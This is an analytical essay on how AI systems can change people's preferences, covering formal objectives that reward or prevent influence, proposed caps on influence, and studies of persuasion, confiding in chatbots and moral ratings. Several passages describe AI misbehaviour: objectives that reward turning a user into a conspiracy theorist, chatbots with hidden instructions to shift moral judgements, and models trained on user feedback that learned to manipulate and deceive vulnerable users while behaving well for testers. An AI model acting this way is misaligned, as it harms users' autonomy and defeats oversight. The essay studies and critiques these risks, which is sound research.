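Scoring every step by the preferences the person had at the start may seem safer, because changing her preferences would not change how the steps are scored. Developers do something like this when they learn a person's preferences once and then train a system to satisfy them over many interactions.

If Bob starts in his natural state, this initial objective protects him, because showing him a conspiracy theory scores −100 and each step without one scores 10. But if he was already a conspiracy theorist when the developers asked for his preferences, the best policy is to show him conspiracy theories forever. If he returns to his natural state by chance, the system will turn him back into a conspiracy theorist, even though he now objects. Asking him again every few months would not necessarily end this lock-in, because he will give the same answers if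 the system has kept him in the same state.

Lock-in can also happen less dramatically. A therapy chatbot that learns a patient's values at his first session may keep encouraging an unhealthy way of thinking he endorsed then, even though he would have begun to question it on his own.

A system that optimises a person's initial preferences can still change them. In an example Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He does not act on this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he lives as a poet, he dislikes it. The best policy by his initial preferences is to make him a poet and keep encouraging him to remain one. By his later preferences, the result scores −10 per step, or about −1,000 over a hundred steps. The policy would be the same if he hated it ten times as much, because the objective does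 not include his later scores.

The assistant makes Derek dislike poetry only because that dislike comes with the life he wanted. An objective that ignores changes in preference therefore does not prevent them. In a more contrived example, the system changes a preference as a means to an end. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. By his initial standard, one unit a day scores −1 and two units score 0. The system can therefore get the best score by making him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three. He then drinks two units, which he now scores at −5.

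### Longer and shorter horizons

Carroll and colleagues prove a general result about the real-time objective, so Bob's case is not just an accident of its numbers. The result applies when there are finitely many states, every action's outcome is certain, and the person has exactly two cognitive states. She starts in the original one, and a particular action, taken in a state of the world that the system can reach, moves her permanently to the other.

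Let r₁ be the highest long-run average score per step that a policy can achieve without ever changing her preferences, judged by those original preferences. Let r₂ be the long-run average that some policy achieves after changing her preferences, judged by the new ones. If r₂ > r₁, then for a long enough horizon every best policy changes her preferences.

The reason is that the system pays for the change only once. Reaching the point where it can change her, and then doing so, costs a fixed amount, while the advantage afterwards keeps growing with the number of steps. With Bob's numbers, the first showing costs 110 points compared with doing nothing, and each later one gains 90. Influence therefore pays once the horizon exceeds

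1 + 110/90 ≈ 2.2

If the gain were only 1 point a step, it would still pay from a horizon of 112 steps. (Bob himself falls outside the theorem, because he recovers as soon as the system stops. He would meet its conditions if the change were permanent.)

This seems to be a reason to use short horizons, although they create a different problem. A system that looks only one step ahead has no incentive to accept −100 now for later gains, and during training it cannot discover kinds of influence that take many steps. Carroll and colleagues illustrate the problem with short horizons using clickbait. A misleading headline gets more immediate engagement than honest news, but it leaves the reader disillusioned with everything the system recommends afterwards.

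Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trusting reader gives 3 to clickbait and 2 to news, and that a disillusioned reader gives 0 to both. A system with a horizon of one step picks clickbait. Over two steps, clickbait followed by anything earns 3, because the clickbait disillusions the reader, while news followed by clickbait earns 5. If the interaction ends after two steps, the reader gets clickbait on the second. But if it continues and the system makes a new two-step plan each day, it shows news every day, because each new plan puts the clickbait off until tomorrow.

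YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, and Carroll and colleagues report that the attempt succeeded. They also point out that a longer horizon might allow a system to discover that habit-forming content keeps people coming back. Adjusting the horizon to remove one kind of influence may therefore introduce another. In one of their constructed cases, influence scores −10 at each of the first two steps and 9 at the third, falling by 1 each step after that, while inaction scores 1 at every step. Influence is best only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps.

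It can be hard to tell how far ahead a system optimises. In 2016, YouTube chose each recommendation by predicting how long the user would keep watching in that session. Session length also depends on later recommendations, so the program was less short-sighted than its one-at-a-time choices made it look. If developers repeatedly retrain the predictor on data from its latest version, each round improves the policy a little. With accurate predictions and stable conditions, the policy eventually becomes the best one for the whole session. Real platforms only partly meet these conditions, so the size of the effect in practice is unclear.

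### Eight ways of scoring

Since changing the horizon does not solve the problem, Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The table assumes that Bob starts in his natural state.

| Objective | How it works | What happens to Bob | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Score each step by his preferences at that step | The system turns him if the horizon is three steps or more | Rewards changing him into someone who gives higher scores |
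| Final | Score every step by his preferences at the end | The system turns him, even with a horizon of one step | Ignores every earlier self |
| Initial | Score every step by his preferences at the start | The system leaves him alone | Locks in his starting preferences, yet can change people like Derek |
| Natural shifts | Score each step by the preferences he would have had then without the system | The system leaves him alone | Gives up on helping him change for the better, yet still makes Derek a poet |
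| Constrained real-time | Score each step by his preferences at that step, but allow only policies under which they develop as they would have anyway | The system leaves him alone | Forbids good influence along with bad, and often most other action |
| Myopic | Score only the next step, by his present preferences | The system leaves him alone | Misses delayed harm, as with clickbait |
| Privileged | Score every step by one set of preferences that somebody has picked as correct | Depends on the set | Somebody has to pick it |
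| ParetoUD | Allow only policies that every reachable self rates at least as high as inaction, and take one that no other such policy improves on for one self without loss to another | The system leaves him alone | Often allows nothing except inaction |

Under the final objective, the system influences Bob so quickly because its actions determine which version of Bob evaluates them. One showing produces an influenced Bob, who gives the showing 100, while doing nothing produces a natural Bob, who gives doing nothing only 10.

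Five of the eight objectives leave Bob alone, but that is not enough to recommend them. Carroll and colleagues give another example with the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she rates being left alone at 10 and a nudge at −100. Once energised, she rates being left alone at −100 and a nudge at 100, and thinks the trainer should have nudged her when she was tired.

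Many people who want the system to leave Bob alone would want the trainer to nudge Diana. But no objective that depends only on the scores and the transition rule can treat the two cases differently, because the scores and the rule are the same in both. One could object that the model leaves out whatever makes the difference, such as the falsehood of the theories. Carroll and colleagues accept this possibility but doubt that developers could record everything relevant in the numbers. I think they are right to doubt this, at least for an assistant that helps with all parts of someone's life.

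### Giving every possible self a veto

ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, deserves a closer look because it tries to allow good influence without anybody having to say which influence is good. Let EU_θ(π) be the expected total score of a policy when the self in state θ judges every step. The rule allows a policy only if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every reachable θ

This condition is called unambiguous desirability, or "UD". "Pareto" is the further requirement that no other allowed policy is better for one self and at least as good for all the others.

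The rule works well for Taylor, who cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The system can encourage either career or leave Taylor stuck. Each possible future Taylor would prefer their own career, but both, like the present Taylor, think either career is better than being stuck, so the system may encourage either. It does not need to compare how strongly the cook and the teacher hold their preferences, because each self compares only its own scores. This avoids the problem of scales that undermines the real-time objective.

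The rule lets a single reachable self block a policy that all the others want. For Bob, it allows only inaction, because even one showing leaves natural Bob 110 points worse off. For the same reason, it forbids the trainer from nudging Diana.

The self that blocks an action may never exist. Suppose an AI tutor could, by being rude enough, make a student hate French so much that he would rather have no lessons at all. That future student is reachable even if the tutor is always polite, so the rule would forbid the tutor from teaching French. A more capable system can bring about more selves, each with a veto, so the rule tends to allow a system less as it becomes more capable. Counting only the selves that result from acceptable influence would require somebody to decide which influence is acceptable, and the rule was meant to avoid that decision.

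The rule can also be too permissive. Carroll and colleagues list making Charlie aim for three units of water as an optimal policy under ParetoUD, though they are unsure whether it is desirable. The policy seems to qualify because each self scores the water Charlie drinks with its own level of anxiety held fixed. Anxiety then cancels out of every comparison with inaction, and all his selves prefer that he drink more. But Charlie's own daily score falls from −1 to −5. Carroll and colleagues' claim that the rule guarantees no harm to any self is true only if we ignore what it is like to become a different self.

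They suggest that when no action passes the test, developers should ask whether to build the system at all. That seems sensible for a system that shows people conspiracy theories, but it's much less convincing for one that reminds people to exercise.

### Why a fuller description of the state does not help

A programmer might try to avoid this by treating the person's cognitive state as part of the state of the world. The full state would then be the pair (s, θ), and a single fixed reward function could depend on both. Economists do much the same when they include a person's listening experience in a fixed utility function for opera.

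For Bob, this function would need a number for showing him conspiracy theories when he already believes them. Influenced Bob would enter 100 and natural Bob would enter −100. The fuller description identifies which Bob is present, but it doesn't settle which Bob should choose the number. If the programmer enters 100 because it reflects how the present Bob feels, she has chosen the real-time objective, perhaps without noticing.

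Carroll and colleagues prove that every objective they consider can be written as an ordinary Markov decision process with a single fixed reward function. For any rule U that assigns a number to a complete history of actions, world states and cognitive states, one can build a process with the same best policies by including the whole history so far in the state and giving no reward until the last step, when the reward is U. This covers an objective that turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist as well as one that protects him. The real-time objective needs only the current cognitive state, while others may need to remember more. But one still has to decide whose evaluation counts before writing the reward function.

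### Limits on how far a system may change someone

If no objective is right, one could accept an imperfect one and limit the harm. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that AI systems cannot avoid influencing people and that designers should therefore govern the influence. They criticise ParetoUD because inaction always passes it, and expect that it would often recommend inaction in practice. (They say that inaction passes because it leaves preferences unchanged. In fact preferences can change under inaction, which passes because the rule compares it with itself.)

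Among several constraints, Kanwal and Tran propose two caps. Let Dₜ be the distance between the person's expected preferences at step t under the system's policy and under a baseline policy. The caps are

D₀ + D₁ + … + D_T ≤ B

Dₜ ≤ δ_max at every step

The system may then maximise its estimate of the person's well-being within these caps. Unlike ParetoUD, the caps allow some change that one of her selves would reject.

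Kanwal and Tran describe B as a limit on total change and δ_max as a limit on its speed, but the formulas do something different. Suppose that under the baseline a woman's interest in gambling would stay at 0 on a ten-point scale for ten days. A system could raise it to 5 in three ways:

| Course of change | Largest daily distance | Sum of distances |
|---|---|---|
| Up by 5 on the first day, then steady | 5 | 50 |
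| Up by half a point every day | 5 | 27.5 |
| No change for nine days, then up by 5 on the tenth | 5 | 5 |

With δ_max at 5 and B at 10, only the last course is allowed, even though it changes her suddenly and leaves her no time to notice. This is because the sum depends on how long she has been different within the period as well as how different she is. To limit the speed of change, the designers would have to cap how much the gap can grow from one day to the next.

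Averaging preferences can also hide influence. If a system pushed half its users towards one political extreme and half towards the other, the expected preferences could match the baseline, making the distance zero. If we write natural Bob as 0 and influenced Bob as 1, a cap of 0.1 on the daily distance allows the system to fully influence one Bob in ten. Both cases would count as influence under Carroll and colleagues' definition, which compares the probabilities of whole sequences of cognitive states. Kanwal and Tran could fix the problem by measuring the distance for each user before averaging.

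These are faults in a first version, and better formulas could remove them. Choosing the baseline is a deeper problem. Kanwal and Tran suggest minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education, but they leave open the baseline, the measure of distance and the size of the caps. Even minimal intervention can be hard to define, because a news feed has to show something. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues count honest news as inaction because a site that ranks by readers' votes would show it by default, but they admit that this is somewhat arbitrary.

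Whoever sets the baseline decides what counts as no influence. If a company used its present product as the baseline, its new system could change people just as much as the old one without any of that change counting toward the caps. If a regulator used a world without the product, the same behaviour might exceed the caps within a week. The user may want a third baseline, such as the way she was developing before she signed up.

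A cap also blocks welcome change, because it limits the size of a change regardless of its direction. If a smoker asks an assistant to help him stop wanting cigarettes, success would be a large divergence from a no-intervention baseline, and so would a campaign to make a non-smoker start. If the baseline were instead a good human counsellor, the assistant's help could fit within the cap. Kanwal and Tran concede that a no-intervention baseline is not enough where existing preferences involve addiction, discrimination or violence, and that preserving someone's agency may then require intervention. But to apply this exception, somebody has to judge which preferences are harmful, and the cap provides no way to do that.

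The other proposed constraints help in some cases. One forbids a system from making the beliefs behind a person's preferences less accurate. This would protect Bob if the conspiracy theories are false, but not Derek, who has made no mistake about the facts. Another requires that the person not reject the whole course of events when she looks back from its end, but Bob would easily meet this requirement after being influenced.

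Kanwal and Tran have not tested the proposal. I think caps make most sense as a precaution for changes that nobody has asked for or yet understands, with a separate procedure for raising the caps. They cannot replace a decision about which changes are good.

### Lock-in without an incentive

A system can also hold someone's preferences in place even when its objective doesn't reward doing so. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models a population in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. Each assistant keeps an estimate, M, of its user's values, V. At each step, M moves towards V by a fraction λ of the gap between them. V also moves towards M by a fraction α of the same gap, because the user relies on an assistant that acts on M. In addition, V moves towards E, the values that would suit the user's current circumstances, by a fraction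 w of the gap between V and E.

Suppose her circumstances change by a constant amount v at each step. If we leave out random changes and the influence of friends, the equations imply that she ends up trailing behind them by

(v/w) × (1 + α/λ)

When v is 1 and w is 0.2, she trails by 5 without an assistant. With an α of 0.2 and an assistant that closes only a tenth of the difference at each step, she trails by 15, because the assistant's outdated picture keeps pulling her back. If the assistant updates fully at every step, she trails by 6.

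Tomašev and colleagues therefore favour alignment that adapts as people and conditions change. The calculation supports this only within their model, which assumes the pull towards the assistant's picture and defines E as what would serve the user best. They acknowledge that resisting a social change is sometimes morally necessary. If another system has just turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist, an assistant that updates quickly will also soon serve influenced Bob.

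### From incentives to behaviour

The results about Bob, Derek and long horizons concern the best policies in models whose designers know every cognitive state and how each one arises. A real system has to learn during training that influencing users increases its reward, and it may never try the actions that have this effect. Training may also end well before the system finds the best policy. So a proof that an objective rewards influence is a reason for developers to look for it, but does not show that any deployed system changes its users.

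The eight objectives also match actual training methods only loosely. Carroll and colleagues match them by assuming that a system can tell a person's cognitive state from what it observes, that different people change in the same ways, and that training covers all the relevant cases. Even under these assumptions, one method can match more than one objective. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a chatbot's answers, and developers train the chatbot to produce answers like the preferred ones. If each word counts as a step, this method resembles the final objective, because people judge an answer after reading it. If each answer counts as a step, it resembles the myopic objective.

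Carroll and colleagues note that flattering chatbots and misleading headlines are consistent with their model's predictions. But flattery has a simpler explanation. If the people who rate the answers already enjoy compliments, training will produce compliments without changing anyone's preferences. Carroll and colleagues also leave open whether current recommenders learn to influence users in harmful ways over the long term. To find out, researchers need to know how users' preferences would have developed without the system, and the most direct way to learn this is to withhold the system from a randomly chosen group.

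## Evidence that AI systems change what people prefer

In the model, Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist by assumption, but changes in real people are harder to interpret. If a woman states a different preference after a month with a chatbot, the chatbot may have changed what she wants or only told her something new. Her preference may also have changed for unrelated reasons, or she may have answered differently without wanting anything different. Researchers have measured opinions, choices of whom to confide in, moral ratings and donations in people who talked to AI systems. A change in any of these measures could have several causes, and only some of them involve a new preference.

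### Opinions and donations

The largest experiments measure political opinions. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people in Britain how far they agreed with a policy, on a scale from 0 to 100. Participants then had a text conversation with a persuader and rated the policy again. The persuaders were either AI systems or humans, who ranged from ordinary survey workers to world champion debaters. A control group instead chatted with ChatGPT about something unrelated to politics. The AI systems moved opinions further than any of the human groups.

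In September 2026 the researchers contacted participants again, and 2,782 of them gave new ratings five to ten months after their conversations. The table shows how many more points their ratings had moved than the control group's.

| Persuader | Right after the conversation | Five to ten months later (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3) |
| Human | 7.3 | 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9) |

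About a seventh of the AI's effect on people's opinions lasted, but what they basically want may not have changed. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When it was limited to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against it. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. So someone who comes to support a rent cap may want cheap housing as much as before but have new beliefs, some of them false, about how to get it.

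A further experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a professional canvasser. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence. When Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants another chance to donate about four and a half months later, they detected no effect of either.

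These effects come from single conversations, which typically lasted 10 to 14 minutes. Someone who talks to a chatbot every day might hear a new argument before the effect of the last one has worn off, and the follow-up cannot show how that would affect them.

### Whom people want to confide in

In three studies, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked 1,951 participants to recall a recent emotional experience and say whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with another participant. Only the second and third studies then randomly assigned people to a five-minute text chat with one or the other, regardless of their preference. Afterwards, people said whether they would choose an AI or a human stranger next time.

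Of the people who had chatted with an AI, 70.1% chose an AI for next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had chatted with a person (an odds ratio of about 2.8). The difference also appeared among people who had originally asked for a human.

The human listeners seem to have caused most of the shift in preferences, although the paper's full title attributes it to the AI. We can infer this from how many people had wanted an AI at the start, which we can work out from the number of people in each group.

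| Conversation partner | Chose an AI before | Chose an AI for next time |
|---|---|---|
| AI (529 people) | 67.7% | 70.1% |
| Human (415 people) | 62.2% | 45.5% |

The share of people choosing an AI hardly rose after a chat with an AI but fell by 17 percentage points after a chat with a person. The change within each row is only a rough guide, because the first question offered "another participant" and the second offered "a human stranger". The study would have needed a third group that talked to nobody to measure how much each kind of partner changed people's choices.

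The choice also came right after the chat, when the experience was fresh. To look for a more lasting change, Shi and colleagues ran a 28-day study with OpenAI. The 981 people in the analysis talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day about personal, open-ended or non-personal topics, which were randomly assigned. At the start and end of the study, they said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues, and they could pick both an AI and a human.

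| Daily topic | Would choose an AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6%, then 43.2% | 82.6%, then 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9%, then 34.4% | 80.5%, then 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2%, then 19.0% | 83.1%, then 81.6% |
| Everyone | 25.4%, then 31.9% | 82.1%, then 76.5% |

The overall shift is small, at 0.12 standard deviations in each direction. But after adjustment for initial preference, the odds of choosing an AI at the end were three times as high in the personal group as in the non-personal group, and 2.25 times as high in the open-ended group. Daily use of ChatGPT did not by itself make people want to confide in it, since those who discussed non-personal topics hardly changed. Most people in the personal group would still choose a human. At least 15% of that group would choose both a human and an AI, since the two shares add up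 to more than 100%.

At the start, 31.6% of the personal group and 20.2% of the non-personal group would already have chosen an AI. If the groups were about equally large, random assignment would very rarely produce such a gap. Dropout is a more likely explanation, because 2,539 people enrolled and only 981 remained in the analysis. People who disliked telling a chatbot about their lives may have left the personal group, and those who stayed may have been more inclined to like it. Adjusting for participants' first answers would only partly correct for this.

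Every group used ChatGPT, so the study can't show whether a month of talking about personal matters with a friend, or writing about them in a diary, would have changed the answers too. The study relied on what people said they would choose, so we do not know whether anyone called a friend less often.

### Learning about a service or wanting something else

Suppose a woman judges a listener by how supportive it is and how free from judgement:

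value = w₁ × support + w₂ × freedom from judgement

She cares more about support than freedom from judgement, so w₁ is 2 and w₂ is 1. She expects a human to score 6 for support and 4 for freedom from judgement, and an AI to score 4 and 6. The human is therefore worth 16 to her and the AI 14. She then chats with an AI, which raises her estimate of its support to 5.1. The AI is now worth 2 × 5.1 + 6 = 16.2, so she chooses it, although her weights haven't changed.

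Her choice would also switch if her estimates stayed the same but the weights were swapped. The human would then be worth 14 and the AI 16, because she would care more about not being judged than about getting support. This would be a change in what she wants from a listener, whereas the first case is learning. If asked whom she would choose, she would give the same answer in both cases.

In the short experiments, people seem mostly to have learned what AI is like rather than changed what they value. After chatting with an AI, people rated its emotional support 1.07 points higher on a seven-point scale than they had expected. Those who had asked for a human but got an AI then rated its support about as highly as people who had chosen an AI had at the start. People who asked for a human and got one found the human less supportive than they had expected. Shi and colleagues asked how much each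 quality mattered to people before the chat but not after it, so they cannot rule out that people's priorities changed, though five minutes seems a short time for that.

Preferences have more time to change over a month. Someone who gets used to a listener who is always available may become less willing to wait for a friend to call back. The restriction to personal conversations doesn't show whether people learned how ChatGPT handles personal troubles or formed a habit of confiding in it, because people who asked it only about non-personal topics had no chance to do either.

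People whose feelings ChatGPT validated more often were more likely to choose an AI at the end, even after adjustment for topic and initial preference. But people who were warming to the chatbot may have told it more about their feelings, which would have given it more to validate.

### Moral ratings

A change in someone's moral judgements might seem better evidence of a change in basic wants. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 young adults recruited at the University of Hong Kong. Each read eight descriptions of bad behaviour, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly, and rated how immoral it was from 1 to 9. After each rating, they talked with a chatbot for five minutes. In four conversations the chatbot discussed the behaviour and had hidden instructions to shift the rating, and in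 the other four it discussed neutral topics such as cats and dogs. Participants rated each case again straight afterwards, and 47 did so again about two weeks later.

The chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. It argued for strictness at least once with only 26 of the 47.

| Conversation | People | First rating | After the chat | Two weeks later |
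|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for leniency | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral, same people | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |
| Argued for strictness | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Neutral, same people | 26 | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

The ratings moved in the direction the chatbot argued for, and the neutral ones barely changed. However, using the first rating to choose that direction introduces regression to the mean. Suppose a student would usually give the manager a 6, but gives him an 8 today because her own manager has just annoyed her. The chatbot argues for leniency. Two weeks later she will probably give about a 6 again, whatever the chatbot said. Unusually low ratings tend to rise for the same reason.

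The flat averages in the neutral rows don't rule this out, because they combine high and low first ratings, and movements towards the middle from each side cancel out. The paper's overall "persuasion index" has the same weakness, because any movement towards the middle counts as success for the persuasive chatbot, while in the neutral condition these movements cancel out.

Teng and colleagues checked for regression by separating the neutral cases with first ratings above 5 from those below. Over the five minutes of the chat, neither set changed significantly, while the ratings that the chatbot had tried to shift did. This is good evidence of an immediate effect. (It is weaker evidence about regression, since people can probably remember a number they gave five minutes ago.)

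To test whether the effect lasted, they compared the ratings after the chat with those two weeks later. The high neutral ratings fell significantly, while those that the chatbot had lowered did not change significantly. They take this to show that the persuasion lasted. But the neutral ratings fell toward the persuaded ones, so the gap between the two sets narrowed. They needed to compare the total change, from first rating to last, in persuaded and neutral cases that started equally high. Persuaded ratings fell by 0.67 over that time. If the high neutral ratings had fallen by 0.4, to take an invented figure, the chatbot would account for only 0.27 of the 0.67 drop.

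The reported effect sizes are also inconsistent. The largest is 2.069 in the abstract and 2.269 in the results. The paper reports an immediate overall effect of 0.181, but the usual formula for paired data gives about 0.49 from the paper's own test. For strictness, dividing the average change by the spread of the ratings gives about 0.95 at two weeks, less than half the published figure. Different formulas can explain some of these discrepancies, but the raw means are a safer guide. They give little support to the paper's claim that the effect grew during the two weeks, since the ratings after the chat and at follow-up did not differ significantly.

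Even a lasting shift might not be a change in values. In the neutral condition nobody discussed the bad behaviour, so five minutes of thinking about it, without any persuasion, might have changed the ratings. The chatbot may also have drawn attention to something a student had missed, such as the pressure on the manager, which could lead her to judge him differently without changing her values. The overall effect on how much punishment people thought the offenders deserved had disappeared by the follow-up.

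### Values in everyday conversations

The chatbots in these experiments were instructed to persuade or console. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) instead examined ordinary use, in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A second rated the risk, from none to severe, that each remaining conversation would distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. A conversation posed a risk to value judgements if, for example, the user kept asking Claude whether her partner was a bad person and accepted its verdicts. More than 95% of the second model's ratings were within one level of a human's, though that is a loose standard on a four-level scale.

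Severe risks were rare. The most common, distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind. The researchers also looked for signs that a distortion had actually happened. They found such signs for beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and for actions in 0.018%, as when somebody sent a message that Claude had drafted and then wrote that it "wasn't me". They found none for value judgements.

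That zero is hard to interpret because the classifier assessed each conversation separately. It can sometimes recognise a false belief from the facts, and a regretted message from the complaint that follows. But it can recognise a distorted value judgement only if the user notices the distortion and objects to it in the same conversation. A user whose values Claude had completely changed would see nothing to object to, so the method would detect almost no cases even if such changes were common. Sharma and colleagues make a similar point, and think their figures for actual distortions are probably underestimates. Finding these cases would require a record of what users valued before they talked to Claude.

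They also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. For this sample they do report an approval rate for conversations with signs of distorted value judgements, so the classifier seems to have flagged some. The rate was well below average, presumably because regret counts as one of those signs.

### Training on users' approval

Developers can use such ratings for training, but training a model to win approval may give it an incentive to influence users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get better feedback. When only 2% of users were vulnerable to this, the models learned to target them and behave properly with everyone else. A tester who tried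 such a model on 100 randomly chosen users would have a 13% chance of including no vulnerable users.

Training can therefore produce manipulative behaviour without anyone asking for it, but the users were simulated, so whether the behaviour changes real people's preferences remains untested here.

Sharma and colleagues later found part of the same pattern in real feedback. Users approved of conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distortion more often than of conversations in general. Approval was also above average when users had apparently adopted a false belief, so it did not show that the conversation had served them well.

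Developers also train on signals other than raw approval. One is the output of a preference model, a program that scores possible answers during training. The researchers tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used it to select from up to 32 answers to each of 360 prompts written to elicit problematic answers. This neither reduced nor substantially increased the share of answers in which the AI took over the user's judgement.

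### What a better experiment would measure

Randomised experiments show that a conversation with an AI can change opinions, donations and moral ratings within minutes. They show a lasting effect only for opinions, and that effect is small. A month of personal conversations plausibly makes people more willing to confide in an AI, but the evidence for this is weaker because participants dropped out and there was no comparison group. None of these studies shows a change in basic wants.

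An experiment to show that AI changes what people prefer would need a comparison group without AI. Few regular users would give up their assistant for a year, but researchers could recruit people who don't have one yet and make half of them wait to get one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the overall rise in the 28-day study, from 25.4% to 31.9%, they would need about 760 people in each group to complete the experiment. If people dropped out at the same rate as in that study, researchers would have to enrol nearly 2,000 per group.

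Researchers would also have to measure how people rate the AI on each quality separately from how important they consider that quality, both before and after the year of use. Records of whom people turned to would be better evidence than statements about whom they would choose. After the year, some participants could stop using the AI for a few months. They should remember most of what they had learned about it, while a preference that depended on habit would probably weaken.

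Finally, the researchers would have to find out whether participants would have objected beforehand to the ways they changed. At the start, each participant could read descriptions of ways she might change and say which she would welcome and which she would want to prevent. Suppose a woman says in January that she would hate to come to prefer confiding in a chatbot to confiding in her sister, but by December she does prefer it and is content. If the researchers surveyed her only in December, they would count her as a satisfied user. With her January answer, they would know that she had changed in a way she had wanted to prevent, and they could use the group without AI to estimate how often such changes happen anyway. They would still need to interpret her January answer carefully, because she gave it before she knew what confiding in the chatbot was like.

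## When overriding or changing a preference counts as consented to

By December, the woman in that imagined experiment has no complaint about a change she would have refused in January. Overriding a preference means acting against it, or replacing it so that the person no longer objects. People who override a preference in either way often say the person agreed. Consent here means permission that a person gives before or during the act, knowing roughly what it involves and free to refuse. If a neighbour borrows the woman's bicycle without asking and she later says she doesn't mind, she has accepted what he did, but she never gave him permission.

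### Three kinds of override

Alice's assistant could override her preferences in three ways.

| What the assistant does | Whose wish it overrides | Who could consent, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses the burger for the sake of her later health | Alice's, tonight | Alice, when she gave the instruction. Her later self can only approve afterwards |
| Orders the burger despite the instruction | The earlier Alice's | The earlier Alice, if she said that she might change her mind. Tonight's Alice agrees, but the wish is not hers |
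| Soothes her worries until she no longer wants to eat well | That of the Alice who wanted to eat well | Alice, before the soothing starts, if she knows its purpose |

If the assistant refuses Alice's request for food, she objects on the spot, so everyone can see the dispute. If it orders the food, nobody objects at the time, even though the earlier Alice had asked it to disregard exactly this request. Soothing her removes the objection itself.

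### Why approval afterwards is not enough

Developers who trained the assistant to soothe Alice could point out that she now endorses what it did. The argument against relying on this retrospective endorsement has four steps:

1. After a change in preference, the approval comes from the changed self.
2. Some changes produce that approval whether or not they were good for the person.
3. If she would approve either way, her approval cannot show that the change was justified.
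4. So approval alone does not justify a change.

The first step is true by definition. The second is only that some changes work this way, such as the hypnosis that makes a woman love her dull job. Others don't, as when Derek became a poet and hated it. Later approval can therefore be evidence that a change was good, but how strong the evidence is depends on how often people also approve of bad changes. Suppose a change is as likely to be bad for someone as good, and people approve of 90% of good changes. If they approve of only 30% of bad ones, the person's approval raises the probability that the change was good from 50% to 75%. If they approve of 90% of bad ones, the probability stays at 50%. Training a system to win approval pushes towards the second case.

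The self who objected beforehand had as much authority to judge her life as the self who approves afterwards. So even if nobody else has that authority, as a defender might argue, it doesn't follow that her later approval makes the change good. If later approval always settled the matter, anyone could cancel her refusal by changing her enough to make her approve.

A woman who learned to love books at school is glad of it, partly because school gave her a reader's tastes. By this argument, her gladness is not enough to justify her schooling, but that does not condemn education. Reading also helps her do things she would have wanted to do anyway, and find books by people who think her school was wrong.

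Being glad about a choice can mislead people even when nobody has influenced them. Elizabeth Harman made this point in 2009 about people who justify a choice by saying they will be glad they made it. In a version of one of her examples, Deborah has a virus. If she becomes pregnant now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at about 40. If she waits three months, there is no risk. If she doesn't wait, she will love the child she has and won't wish she had had a different one. She will therefore be glad she didn't wait, but that is a bad reason for not waiting.

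### Judging nudges by what people think of them

Governments meet the same problem when they nudge people, which means steering their choices without removing options or making them costly. A library cafeteria might list its healthy dishes first. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, Sunstein (2017) sorts the cases by what people wanted beforehand. Luke wants to take his heart medicine but forgets, so his doctor sends him text messages. Ted wants to stop smoking, and gruesome pictures on cigarette packets help him quit. Both are glad of the result afterwards.

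Mary is harder. Her employer enrols her automatically in a cheap health plan, and she likes it. Had the default been an expensive plan with better cover, she would have liked that one instead. The test approves of both defaults, so Sunstein thinks that the planner has to look directly at people's welfare, or at what informed people pick when they choose actively. He adds that the test still excludes any plan Mary would dislike. But this protects her less the better the planner is at changing what she likes, and a planner who could make her like anything would face no limit at all. (Sunstein himself recalls the end of Orwell's *1984*, where Winston Smith loves Big Brother.)

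Robert Sugden objects that Thaler and Sunstein switch between two readings of their test. As Sunstein understands him, one reading covers people who admit to a self-control problem, and Sugden thinks there are few of them. The other appeals to hidden preferences that a planner claims to know. In reply, Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had any issue of self-control, and 70% said they did. This gives some reason to think many people would welcome help, but admitting to a self-control problem does not amount to consenting to a particular nudge.

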